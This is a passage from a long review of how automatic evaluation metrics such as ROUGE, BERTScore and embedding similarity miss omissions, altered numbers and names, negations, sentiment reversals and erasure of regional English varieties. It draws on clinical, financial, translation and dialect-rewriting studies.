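Metrics that check facts instead of matching words have the same weakness if they report only precision. Santillana (2026) tested this in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* with questions about Formula 1 racing strategy, such as why a driver changed tyres when they did. Timing data made it possible to list every checkable fact a good explanation should include. Precision was the share of a model's claims that the data supported, and recall was the share of the listed facts that the model stated correctly.

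In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 was the most precise of six leading models, at 89%, but it stated only 46% of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less precise, at 82%, but stated 84% of the facts. When Santillana combined precision and recall into a single score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and Grok 4.3 came last.

The Portuguese result is the most extreme. In English, Grok stated 0.84 of the facts and had the best combined score, so its coverage isn't always low. When the models were told to include every supportable fact, average recall across five models fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five improved.

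Santillana could measure exact recall only because the list of facts was complete. Most sources have no such list, which is one reason many fact-checking metrics report only precision.

### Similar ROUGE scores, different losses

A 2026 forum post describes an informal experiment to find losses that an overall ROUGE score might hide. The experiment compared BART, a summarisation model, with DistilBART, a smaller version trained to imitate it. On 1,000 news articles, BART scored 0.240 on ROUGE-L and DistilBART scored 0.232, a difference many evaluators would consider negligible.

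The experiment then used software to look for six kinds of content in each article and its summary. For each kind, let *X* be 1 if the article contains it and 0 if not, and let *Y* be 1 if the summary preserves it and 0 if not. The measure, called the coverage ratio, is

$$\text{coverage ratio} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)}$$

The entropy *H(X)* is the uncertainty about whether an article contains that kind of content. The mutual information *I(X;Y)* is how much knowing *Y* reduces that uncertainty. A ratio of 1 means that we can tell from the summaries exactly which articles contained the content, and 0 means that the summaries give no information about this.

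| Kind of content | BART | DistilBART |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.238 | 0.266 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.251 |
| Money | 0.210 | 0.293 |
| Dates | 0.185 | 0.230 |
| Numbers | 0.273 | 0.306 |
| Negation | 0.107 | 0.120 |

DistilBART scored higher on all six, with the largest gap for money. In another write-up of the same experiment, it clearly leads on only four, with no obvious winner for people and negation.

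The coverage ratio depends partly on how many articles mention a kind of content, so a ratio of 0.21 doesn't mean that the model kept 21% of it. Suppose half of the articles mention money, and the summaries mention it for half of those articles and for no others. The ratio is 0.31. If 90% of the articles mention money and the summaries still mention it for half of them, the ratio falls to 0.20. The two models' ratios for the same kind of content can be compared because both models summarised the same articles, but comparing a ratio for money with one for negation is unsafe.

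The yes-or-no record is also crude. An article with ten sums of money counts the same as an article with one, and a summary can get full credit without preserving all ten. The measure doesn't account for whether the task required the content, so some of the losses may be reasonable cuts. The post doesn't report the length of the summaries, and longer summaries would tend to keep more of the content.

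The post attributes BART's higher ROUGE-L to its freer paraphrasing, which is odd because the metric counts exact word matches. Both models are several years old. The experiment is a useful illustration that outputs with nearly equal ROUGE scores can differ in what they leave out, but it is weak evidence that a higher ROUGE score generally means worse coverage.

### How often do AI-written notes leave things out?

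Clinical notes are better evidence of how common omissions are, because clinicians have checked many of them by hand. Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to their five scribes and graded the notes against lists of key facts. On average, the scribes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of the facts, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy, much like the worked example above.

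In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, 18% of 356 notes had an accidental omission and 11.5% had invented content. Most of the omissions were minor. The physicians rated only seven, or 2% of the notes, as posing a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected them.

Summaries of existing records also often leave things out. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements. They also cite *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), which found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries. In that study, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

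In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that only 23.1% of confirmed errors were omissions, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. They ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and used two AI models to check possible errors in the 565 resulting notes.

Part of the difference probably comes from the checking procedure. Fox and colleagues told the models to reject a possible error whenever they could defend doing so. The models confirmed 32.2% of possible dose or measurement errors but only 6.1% of possible omissions. A wrong dose is easy to confirm from the text, but confirming an omission requires judging what belonged in the note. With a more lenient instruction, one of the models confirmed 79.0% of all possible errors in the same sample, up from 9.3%.

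The studies' results differ less when we count notes instead of errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in the physicians' pilot. Both figures suggest that a metric that barely reacts to omissions would pass many faulty notes.

### Finding what is missing without a reference

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to find omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. A hospital that uses AI to write the summary has no clinician's version to compare it with, so a recall score against a reference isn't available. OmitEHR instead learns from old summaries what clinicians tend to include. It works in four steps:

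1. A language model labels each sentence in 5,000 past hospital records according to whether the clinician's summary stated its content, reflected it indirectly or left it out.
2. A smaller model trains on most of these records to predict which sentences a clinician would include, using each sentence's wording, its position and the rest of the record.
3. For a new record, the smaller model ranks the sentences and keeps the top 100.
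4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100. Any sentence that it doesn't cover becomes a possible omission.

This procedure handles importance and coverage separately, which none of the similarity scores do. It also checks one specific sentence at a time, which matters because LLM judges are close to chance at noticing omissions when asked a general question about a note (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*).

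The researchers compared OmitEHR with a version in which a language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the importance of every sentence. Both versions screened AI-written summaries of 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions from each version without knowing which version had produced them.

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | Language model judging importance |
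|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| By both clinicians | 2.8 | 0.7 |

In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, compared with 12 for the other version. This comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The review included no decoys (sentences that the summary already covered or that were clearly unimportant), so we don't know how often the clinicians would have confirmed those too. Each possible omission also came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have swayed them. They reviewed only what the detectors had found, so the number of omissions that both versions missed is unknown.

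Also, if the clinicians OmitEHR learned from routinely left out something important, the model would learn to treat it as unimportant.

### Losses that fall on one group

An average score can also hide whether summaries leave out more information about one group than another. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of the care needs of 617 older people in London and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings. The paired texts described the same needs, so a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the models.

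Google's Gemma used 4.5% fewer words about physical health in the women's summaries than in the men's, and 7.5% fewer about mental health. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million checks, so the difference came mainly from omission. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women.

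Rickman measured sentiment and counted words and themes, but did not compute ROUGE, BERTScore or embedding similarity. The study therefore shows that erasure can affect two groups unequally, but not whether those scores would have revealed it. The size of the difference suggests that it would have been hard to detect with them. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, and the women's contained 674 fewer physical-health words in total, or about one fewer word in every five or six summaries. A loss that small would change a word-based recall score very little. Rickman also points out that a similarity score between the paired summaries could show that they differ without showing that disability had been left out.

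### Would a good reference and a recall score be enough?

Someone could reply that these problems come from using the metrics badly. If the reference contains everything the task requires, and the evaluator reports recall instead of precision or F1, then an omission must lower the score. Some evidence supports this. As described earlier, BERTScore's recall tracked human ratings of preserved meaning much better than its precision did. In *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), the word-overlap metric BLEU correlated most strongly with physicians' preferences about completeness. The paper suggests that longer texts offer more words to match, so BLEU may have been tracking length. Even so, length is a reasonable clue to completeness when one summary leaves out half the content.

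The scores are a less useful clue to missing content when a long, fluent text lacks one item. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) compared AI-written notes with notes by physicians. Automated scores favoured the AI-written notes, but clinicians rated them slightly less complete than the physicians' notes, at 4.00 out of 5 compared with 4.16.

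Good references are also hard to get. In their study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues found material discrepancies, most often missing facts, in all 98 of the clinician-written reference notes they checked. Using several references makes it more likely that one of them mentions the allergy, but averaging the scores would then reduce the penalty for an output that leaves it out.

Even with a complete reference, recall can stay high when an output leaves out something important, as in the worked example, where it was 0.975. Recall alone also rewards padding, since a model that copies the entire record will include nearly everything in the reference.

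A stronger version of the reply replaces the reference text with a list of required facts and counts how many the output states. This removes the effect of wording and gives a short fact the same weight as a long one. But if the list has 20 facts and only the allergy is missing, recall is 0.95, and the summary still passes at a threshold of 0.9. To reject it reliably, the evaluator needs a rule that fails any summary that omits an allergy, whatever its overall score. Such a rule can work well, but someone who understands the task has to write it.

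## Do the scores notice a wrong number, a wrong name or a reversed claim?

A substitution can leave a text's length and nearly all of its wording unchanged. ROUGE loses only the matches for the changed words. An embedding-based score falls only to the extent that the encoder represents the old and new words differently, and encoders distinguish some kinds of content much better than others.

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) compares how heavily metrics penalize different errors, using DEMETR, a 2022 collection of translations with deliberate errors. The table shows two of the metrics tested, cosine similarity between embeddings from the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and BLEURT, which encodes the reference and the candidate with a BERT model and predicts a human rating. Larger numbers mean larger penalties.

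| Error in the candidate | Sentence encoder | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Claim negated | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Word misspelled | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Gender changed | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With both metrics, a wrong number cost less than a spelling mistake.

### Numbers and units

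Suppose a reference reads "The dose is 500 mg twice a day". A candidate with "50 mg" matches seven of the eight words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.875. A candidate with "0.5 g" gives the correct dose but matches only six, so it scores 0.75 (counting "0.5" as one word). A candidate with "499 mg" would get the same score as the one with "50 mg", because ROUGE treats any two different strings as equally different.

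An encoder could do better by placing 499 close to 500 and 50 further away. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether BERTScore benefits from this. They changed only one number at a time in 9,227 sentences from social media, financial news and company filings. Random edits moved the number up or down, usually by no more than 100%. Rule-based edits turned, for example, 3.5 into 3.56, 1,000 into 10,000, or 2025 into 2029. A language model screened out impossible dates and implausible figures.

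BERTScore passed a test if the smaller numerical change got the higher score. Both changes were to the same sentence in one test and to different sentences in a harder one.

| Accuracy | BERT, random edits | BERT, rule-based edits | FinBERT, random edits | FinBERT, rule-based edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 92.1% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 84.3% |
| Different sentences | 67.3% | 48.2% | 67.7% | 48.6% |

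Training BERT further on 1.8 million financial documents, which produced FinBERT, made almost no difference. The paper's headline figure of 49% comes from rule-based edits to a different set of sentences, where guessing would give 50%.

That figure probably makes BERTScore look worse than it is. The answer key measures each change by the plain difference between the two numbers and appears to ignore units. Rewriting 110 million as 0.11 billion counts as a change of nearly 110, so a metric that correctly treated the two as equal would score lower. The key also counts a rise from $1,000 to $1,100 as larger than a rise from $2 to $20, which many analysts would dispute. The same-sentence results are easier to interpret and show that BERTScore does respond to the size of a numerical change.

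For grading, however, how high wrong numbers score matters more than how they rank against each other, because a metric could rank them all perfectly and still pass every one. BERTScore gave 0.97 to a pair of sentences, one reporting a 2% increase in revenue and the other a 20% increase.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the way encoders split numbers. An encoder has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and breaks up any number that isn't in it. "3.56" becomes "3", "." and "56", and none of these pieces has the value 3.56. The paper compares three sentences in which revenue increases by 3.56%, 4% and 40%. The sentences with 4% and 40% scored 0.976, higher than the 0.964 for 3.56% and 4%, which are much closer in value. The extra pieces of "3.56" have no good match in the sentence with "4", which lowers the average, whereas "4" and "40" are single tokens and can be matched with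 each other.

Splitting explains the lower of these scores better than the higher one, since neither "4" nor "40" is split. The two may match because they occur in similar contexts and the rest of the sentence is identical here. The paper suggests that they match because they share a digit, but this is less likely because the encoder looks up each number as a separate vocabulary entry, without using its digits.

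Other evidence suggests that splitting is only part of the problem. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. Across all number formats, the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Writing the numbers as words helped most encoders only slightly. The encoders generally did better when the researchers removed the surrounding context, which suggests that the rest of the sentence outweighs the number in the embedding.

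This task is harder than comparing a candidate with a reference, because the encoder has to represent what "over 15%" means, so a low score doesn't prove that an encoder can't distinguish 20% from 5%. Some encoders did much better with certain formats. The best result was 74%, on numbers such as 0.8.

*CTest-Metric* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine. When CT scan reports contained several deliberate errors, BERTScore fell by about 0.02, the smallest change of any metric tested. GREEN, a metric for radiology reports, fell by 0.61. The two falls aren't directly comparable, because BERTScore's range is so narrow that 0.02 may be a substantial fall for that metric. But someone who saw a score of 0.88 instead of 0.90 would have little reason to suspect several errors in a scan report.

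### Correct answers in a different form

Correct outputs can also lose points for expressing a quantity differently, like the earlier translation that gave 5ft 11in as 1.80 metres. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) gives a similar example for BLEURT, in which the reference said that air pollution kills 1.3 million people each year. A candidate with "one point three million" scored 0.682, while one with "6.9 million" scored 0.767.

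Extracting the numbers and comparing them directly catches the second candidate, but a simple version of this check would also reject the first. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this kind of check on translations between English and German. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the numbers, for instance when "3 pm" became "15:00". A more reliable check would need to convert units, clock formats and numbers written as words.

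### Names and pronouns

Chen and Eger designed their tests to separate meaning from wording. For each reference, they created a true paraphrase and a copy of the reference with an error in it. A metric passed if it gave the paraphrase the higher score.

Across nine kinds of error in meaning, ROUGE passed 29% of the translation tests, BERTScore passed 61%, and BLEURT passed 80%, the highest of the established metrics. COMET, which predicts human ratings as BLEURT does but also uses the source text, passed 67%. Most of these metrics did particularly badly on names, numbers and pronouns. They detected omissions more reliably, but these tests removed words from single sentences, where each word has a large effect on the score.

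The paper gives these examples of failures:

| Metric | Change in the wrong candidate | Wrong candidate | True paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | George W. Bush becomes "she" | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| BLEURT | The country Mali becomes "Melissa" | 0.834 | 0.787 |
| BARTScore | "Reagan and I" becomes "Nicole and I" | −1.527 | −2.104 |
| COMET | "is critically important" becomes "is not critically important" | 1.086 | 1.067 |

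(BARTScore's scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.)

Replacing a name caused one of the larger score drops in the DEMETR comparison, but a good paraphrase can lower the score even more.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searched for edits BERTScore failed to penalise. Many of the edits it found changed articles, numbers or pronouns. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised one score by 0.28%, and changing "He" to "They" raised another by 0.17%. But when the researchers applied such swaps to the whole dataset, they found that BERTScore failed to penalise them only in particular sentences.

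### Reversed claims

Adding one word can reverse the claim of a long sentence and barely lower its embedding similarity to the original. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026), a 44-word sentence says that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. With SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, changing this to "may not be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 for "may very well be available".

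The example is only one sentence, but it shows that a negation can change an embedding less than an apparently harmless phrase does. The negated sentence doesn't strictly contradict the original, though, because funding that may be available may also not be available. "Very well" isn't entirely harmless either, since it makes the writer sound more confident.

The same paper includes a much larger test, in which a language model rewrote sentences from US federal regulations. Some rewrites made slight changes that kept the meaning, and others contradicted or distorted the original. Cosine similarity to the nearest passage in the regulations separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.919, far better than the funding example suggests. However, the faithful rewrites stayed very close to the original wording, so a metric could do well here just by measuring resemblance to the original.

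Many negation tests have the opposite bias. They compare a one-word reversal with a thorough rewording, so they can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. Both kinds of test are useful, but neither measures how often embeddings generally fail to reflect negation.

### Opposite sentiment

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, studied errors that reverse the sentiment of a text. As an example of how serious these errors can be, they cite Facebook's apology after its software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested him.

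The researchers first edited 100 restaurant reviews by hand. BERTScore was 0.86 when "Their pizza is the best" became "Their pizza is the worst", and 0.90 after a harmless edit from "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza". Across all the reviews, the average scores for reversed sentiment and harmless edits differed by at most three points out of 100 on each of the three metrics.

Saadany and Orăsan attribute BERTScore's result to opposites such as "great" and "terrible" appearing in similar contexts. An encoder that learns from context therefore tends to give them similar embeddings.

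They also tested the metrics on real errors, using Twitter's translations of 1,700 tweets, which native speakers had checked. For the 1,400 English tweets, they compared each original with a translation back into English. BERTScore's average fell consistently as the translations lost more of the sentiment, while METEOR's average was nearly the same for good and bad translations. For Arabic and Spanish tweets translated into English, BERTScore's average was only about eight points lower when the sentiment was wrong.

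An average can hide large errors on individual tweets. One translation turned happiness into anger but still had a BERTScore of 0.89. Another began "My love is like clouds" where the reference had "Sweetie like clouds", and scored 0.52 even though the annotators judged that it kept the sentiment.

### From constructed errors to real ones

The early studies can seem to contradict each other about negation and swapped names. He et al. tested 18 kinds of deliberate error in fluency or consistency, along with tricks such as submitting the source as its own summary. BERTScore and ROUGE both failed on shortened summaries. BERTScore's recall version also failed when the candidate copied the whole source, and ROUGE failed on altered punctuation. He et al. don't list negation or swapped names as failures for either metric, but Chen and Eger found that both metrics often failed on errors like these.

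The two studies used different tests. He and colleagues checked whether the average score fell as they added more errors to a good text, and they counted any fall, however small, as a pass. Chen and Eger checked whether the damaged text scored below a true paraphrase. They point out that the leading metrics mostly exceeded 95% on DEMETR, which also compares damaged text with an undamaged version of the same text. So the scores usually fall after a substitution, but often by less than they do after a legitimate change in wording. The 2025 and 2026 work on numbers supports this reading.

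None of these experiments measures how many wrong outputs a metric passes in practice, which also depends on how often the model makes the error. Suppose that 5% of summaries contain a wrong number, and that a threshold passes 90% of those summaries and 95% of the correct ones. About 4.7% of the summaries that pass would still contain a wrong number, so the check would barely reduce the error rate. A constructed test might help us estimate the 90% pass rate, but the 5% error rate has to come from real outputs.

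Even the estimate of 90% could be wrong, because a constructed error is usually the only change to a copy of the reference. Real outputs often differ from the reference in other ways that also lower the score. When Chen and Eger combined a wrong number with a negation, the metrics' accuracy rose by 28 percentage points on average. They also tested BARTScore on real errors in summaries, and it chose the correct summary 80% of the time, compared with 43% on their constructed tests. The constructed tests were harder partly because the wrong text matched the reference's wording much more closely than the correct text did.

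*On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends testing with synthetic errors. It accepts that natural errors are more valuable, but argues that developers rarely have enough of them and that software engineers routinely test invented edge cases. This is a good reason to use synthetic errors to look for weaknesses. As models improve, their natural errors may also become more like synthetic ones, such as a single wrong figure in an otherwise excellent text. If so, results from older, weaker systems would understate the problem.

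Constructed tests can also make a metric look more reliable than it is. In a 2021 evaluation, COMET mostly scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich then used metrics to choose between translations. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations from a model and selected the one with the highest average score when compared with the others. About 4.5% of the numbers in the selected translations were wrong when they used BLEU or chrF++, which both measure overlapping text, compared with 7.2% and 16.6% for two versions of COMET.

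In the 2021 evaluation, the wrong number was the only fault, so even a small penalty ranked the correct translation first. The samples had many different faults, so one with a wrong number could score highest if it was better in other respects. The model's ordinary translations, produced without any of these metrics, had the fewest mismatched numbers. COMET's weakness with numbers therefore became much more harmful once the researchers used its scores to select the output.

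## Do the scores notice a change of voice, politeness or certainty?

Register is the variety of language people use in a particular situation. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) lists purpose, audience and mode (speech or writing) among the things that define it. A doctor might tell a colleague that a patient "presented with dyspnoea" and tell the patient's daughter that her father came in short of breath. Dialect depends more on who is speaking than on the situation, and certainty is partly a matter of content. The earlier definition of register distortion covers register, dialect and certainty because a change in any of them can give the reader a different impression of the speaker or the claim while the topic and the basic facts stay the same.

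Embedding similarity is supposed to give the doctor's two sentences a high score. The score can therefore help check whether they describe the same symptom, but it is nearly useless for checking whether the wording suits the daughter.

ROUGE has a different problem. It is sensitive to every changed word, but whether a change raises or lowers the score depends on the register of the reference. Suppose an Indian office worker asks a model to tidy up an email, and the reference is "Please complete the task and reply promptly". The candidate "Please complete the task and respond promptly" matches six of the seven words and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.86. "Kindly complete the needful and revert promptly", which keeps the writer's Indian English ("revert" here means "reply"), matches four and gets 0.57. If the reference is instead "Kindly do the needful and revert promptly", the second candidate scores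 higher.

### What encoders learn about style

Training an encoder on similarity in meaning does little to make it represent style. "Kindly reply" and "Please reply" imply each other, so they are equivalent under labels such as entailment and contradiction, which Reimers and Gurevych used to train Sentence-BERT.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 ways of representing text on 96 datasets in which style matters. One group of tests checked whether a method gave higher cosine similarity to pairs of texts with the same label, such as the same author, than to other pairs.

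| Method | Overall style score (out of 100) | AUROC on fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD, trained to recognise authors | 50.8 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa-large, without similarity training | 47.1 | 0.69 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, trained for meaning | 40.3 | 0.64 |
| Counts of words such as "the" and "you" | 36.5 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, trained for meaning | 34.7 | 0.53 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B is among the best encoders on a standard benchmark of general-purpose embeddings, but here it did worse than counting common words. The result for RoBERTa suggests that language models pick up a good deal of style and that training for meaning suppresses it, although the comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in other ways. The benchmark used here also mostly tests whether encoders can tell authors apart, with only 12 datasets on register and three on dialect.

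Embeddings do change with style, however. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that variation in style, as well as in topic, affects how widely a set of embeddings spreads out. In the funding example from Kersting and colleagues, the more confident "may very well be available" moved the embedding further than a negation did. But an evaluator can't tell from a lower cosine whether the style or the content changed. And when the forbidden change is as small as "please" for "kindly", the cosine may hardly fall.

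### Erasing markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, tested how often language models remove features of particular varieties of English when they tidy up a text. They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and 539 in American English as a baseline.

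The researchers also listed 108 markers of the three non-American varieties. Lexical markers are words such as "prepone" (to move to an earlier time). Pragmatic markers convey politeness or social position, such as "kindly" or the Singaporean particle "lah". Syntactic markers are constructions such as "discuss about".

Five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewrote every text under three prompts, producing 22,350 outputs. The baseline prompt called for more professional and grammatically correct text. The neutral prompt called for better clarity and grammar. The preservation prompt called for the same, with an added instruction to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions".

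If *M* is the number of markers in a text, the erasure rate is

$$\text{erasure rate} = \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{output}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

For example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back" contains three markers. If only "revert back" remains in the output, the rate is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. The rate is undefined for a text without markers. The researchers used the embedding similarity between the original and the output to measure whether the meaning was preserved.

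These are the averages under the baseline prompt:

| Model, in order of similarity | Similarity | Erasure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (Mistral-7B) | 0.857 | 0.205 |
| Second | 0.805 | 0.152 |
| Third | 0.764 | 0.145 |
| Fourth | 0.662 | 0.073 |
| Lowest (Qwen3-8B) | 0.589 | 0.035 |

The models rank in the same order on both measures. Someone who used similarity to choose the model that best preserved the original text would have picked Mistral-7B, whose erasure rate was nearly six times that of Qwen3-8B.

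Qwen3-8B's result is strange, though, because a model that changes a text enough to lower the similarity to 0.589 would normally lose many of the markers too. Navneet and colleagues suggest that its training included more varieties of English, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that some outputs included commentary that quoted the original. The commentary would lower the similarity, but the quoted markers would count as preserved because the software counts a marker wherever it appears. The paper doesn't report a check for this.

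### What the 10% figure counts

The paper's headline is that models erase 10.26% of cultural markers. But its breakdown by type of marker gives a much higher figure for the baseline prompt:

| Type of marker | Chances to erase | Erased | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 990 | 708 | 71.5% |
| Syntactic | 830 | 467 | 56.3% |
| Lexical | 1,300 | 482 | 37.1% |
| All | 3,120 | 1,657 | 53.1% |

The headline figure is an average over all three prompts, but that explains little of the gap, because the average erasure rate for the baseline prompt alone is only 11.56%.

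The averages probably count texts without markers as zeros, even though the formula excludes them. The paper reports its averages for 1,490 texts per model, which is the whole collection, including the 539 American texts. The collection contains only 624 markers, so at least 866 texts have none, which contradicts the paper's statement that every text was selected for containing one. If about 22% of the texts had markers and the rest counted as zero, a true rate of 53.1% would shrink to the reported 11.56%.

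So 53.1% is a better estimate of the share of markers the models erased. The models' ranking doesn't change, because all five rewrote the same texts and so the zeros lower every rate by the same factor. With that factor removed, Mistral-7B appears to have erased about nine in ten markers and Qwen3-8B about one in six.

Similarity averages such as Mistral-7B's 0.857 come mostly from texts that had no marker to lose, so we can't tell from them how similar the outputs that lost markers were. The paper's regression predicts that an output that lost all its markers will have a similarity only 0.089 lower than one that lost none, which is less than half a standard deviation. A similarity threshold would therefore separate the two poorly.

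No speakers of these varieties judged the outputs, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 between the similarity score and human judgments, but it also says its validation involved no human subjects, and it doesn't explain where those judgments came from. A language model agreed with the automatic marker counts 89% of the time, which helps confirm that the markers disappeared but doesn't show that the writers would have minded losing them.

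Speakers of the variety would be especially useful for judging what Navneet and colleagues call false preservation, in which a marker survives but loses its function. In Indian English, "kindly" can express respect for someone of higher rank, and a rewrite may keep the word but reduce it to ordinary politeness. With Mistral-7B, such cases rose from 8% under the baseline prompt to 23% under the preservation prompt. The erasure rate counts them all as successes, so it overstates how much the preservation prompt helped. But in the paper's example, "Kindly" is followed by the same request before and after, and it's hard to see what changed without the surrounding text. A speaker would have to read the whole email to decide.

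### Did the user ask for the change?

One objection is that a user who asks for a more professional text has asked for these changes. If so, they are not register distortion, which covers only changes that the task did not allow.

This objection is right for some markers. Many employers would consider "discuss about" a mistake, and a request for correct grammar covers it. A Singaporean applying for a job in London may well want "lah" removed. The objection is less convincing for the change from "Respected sir" to "Hello", because a request for a more professional text would hardly call for a less formal greeting.

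The other two prompts are a better test. The neutral prompt didn't mention professionalism, but the average erasure rate was only 19% lower than under the baseline prompt. The preservation prompt explicitly told the model to keep regional expressions, and the rate was 29% lower than under the baseline. After the same correction for zeros, the models still erased roughly 38% of the markers under the preservation prompt. The objection may apply to much of the erasure under the baseline prompt, but it can't apply to erasure that happened when the model was told to keep the expressions.

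Average similarity was 0.742 under the baseline prompt, 0.750 under the neutral prompt and 0.755 under the preservation prompt. Cosine similarity doesn't take the task into account, so a change gets the same score whether the user requested it or forbade it.

### When 0.95 means that the meaning survived

Researchers who study voice sometimes use cosine similarity to rule out a change in meaning. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite stories, essays, speeches and other texts. They compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite, using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Since 87% of the similarities were above 0.95, they concluded that the rewrites preserved the core meaning.

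To check this, four of the researchers rated 20 pairs of Reddit stories on a three-point scale. The average was 2.97, so nearly every rating was the highest possible. This is reasonable evidence that the rewrites usually kept the story, but it can't rule out less common failures. Even if none of the 20 rewrites contained a serious error, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The scale also measured only differences in *information*, so a rewrite could get full marks after losing the writer's voice.

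The rewrites do seem to have changed the voice. They used fewer pronouns, swear words and conversational words such as "yeah" and "um". The researchers also trained classifiers on the original texts to predict authors' traits, such as age, gender and personality. On the rewrites, the classifiers' F1 scores fell by about 0.05 to 0.09, and their errors were skewed toward certain labels, such as older, male or Democrat.

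Part of that fall may have occurred because the classifiers had learned from human writing and did worse on text in a different style, even when it still contained clues to the author's traits. Sourati and colleagues therefore also looked at individual clues, and found that many no longer had a statistically significant link with the trait. But some of those links had barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and the use of pronouns was already weak, and only fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

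Some of the 12 rewriting prompts asked for a change of style, so the earlier objection applies to them. In one story, a captive strapped to a chair could still "rotate my torso back and forth". After rewriting with the prompt for academic style, this became "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained", which is absurd in a story but more or less what the prompt requested. The objection is weaker when the prompt asked only for correct grammar, because someone who asks for that is less likely to want a different voice.

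### Measuring register directly

Nieth and colleagues measured register without using embeddings. They counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, such as past-tense verbs and nouns formed from verbs, in human and AI-written texts from five registers: conversation, academic writing, instructions, fiction and news. For each register, they calculated how far apart the two collections were:

$$\text{distance}^2 = \overline{k(\text{human},\text{human})} + \overline{k(\text{model},\text{model})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{human},\text{model})}$$

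Here *k* measures how alike the feature counts of two texts are, and each bar is an average over pairs of texts. The terms nearly cancel if the two collections have the same mix of features, and the distance grows if texts resemble others from their own collection more than texts from the other.

In every register, all seven open models tested were further from the human texts than two samples of human texts were from each other. The gap was largest in conversation, where the models wrote too much as if conveying information and not enough as if talking to another person. The best model varied by register, so a single overall ranking would have been misleading.

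This method measures what the similarity scores miss, but it can't replace them for checking individual outputs. It compares collections of 600 texts of about 400 tokens each, so it can show that a model's news articles are generally unlike human ones but not that a particular email is too blunt. The models wrote new texts from a description of the situation, so the study doesn't show how often they distort the register of a text they rewrite. No readers judged whether the differences mattered.

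### Literary translation

A good literary translator often has to depart from the original wording to preserve its effect. *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) tested whether automatic metrics reflect this, using six short passages from poems, stories and thrillers in English and Russian. Professional literary translators translated some passages into Dutch and Catalan from scratch and corrected machine translations of others, so that each passage in the results had a human translation, a machine translation and a corrected machine translation.

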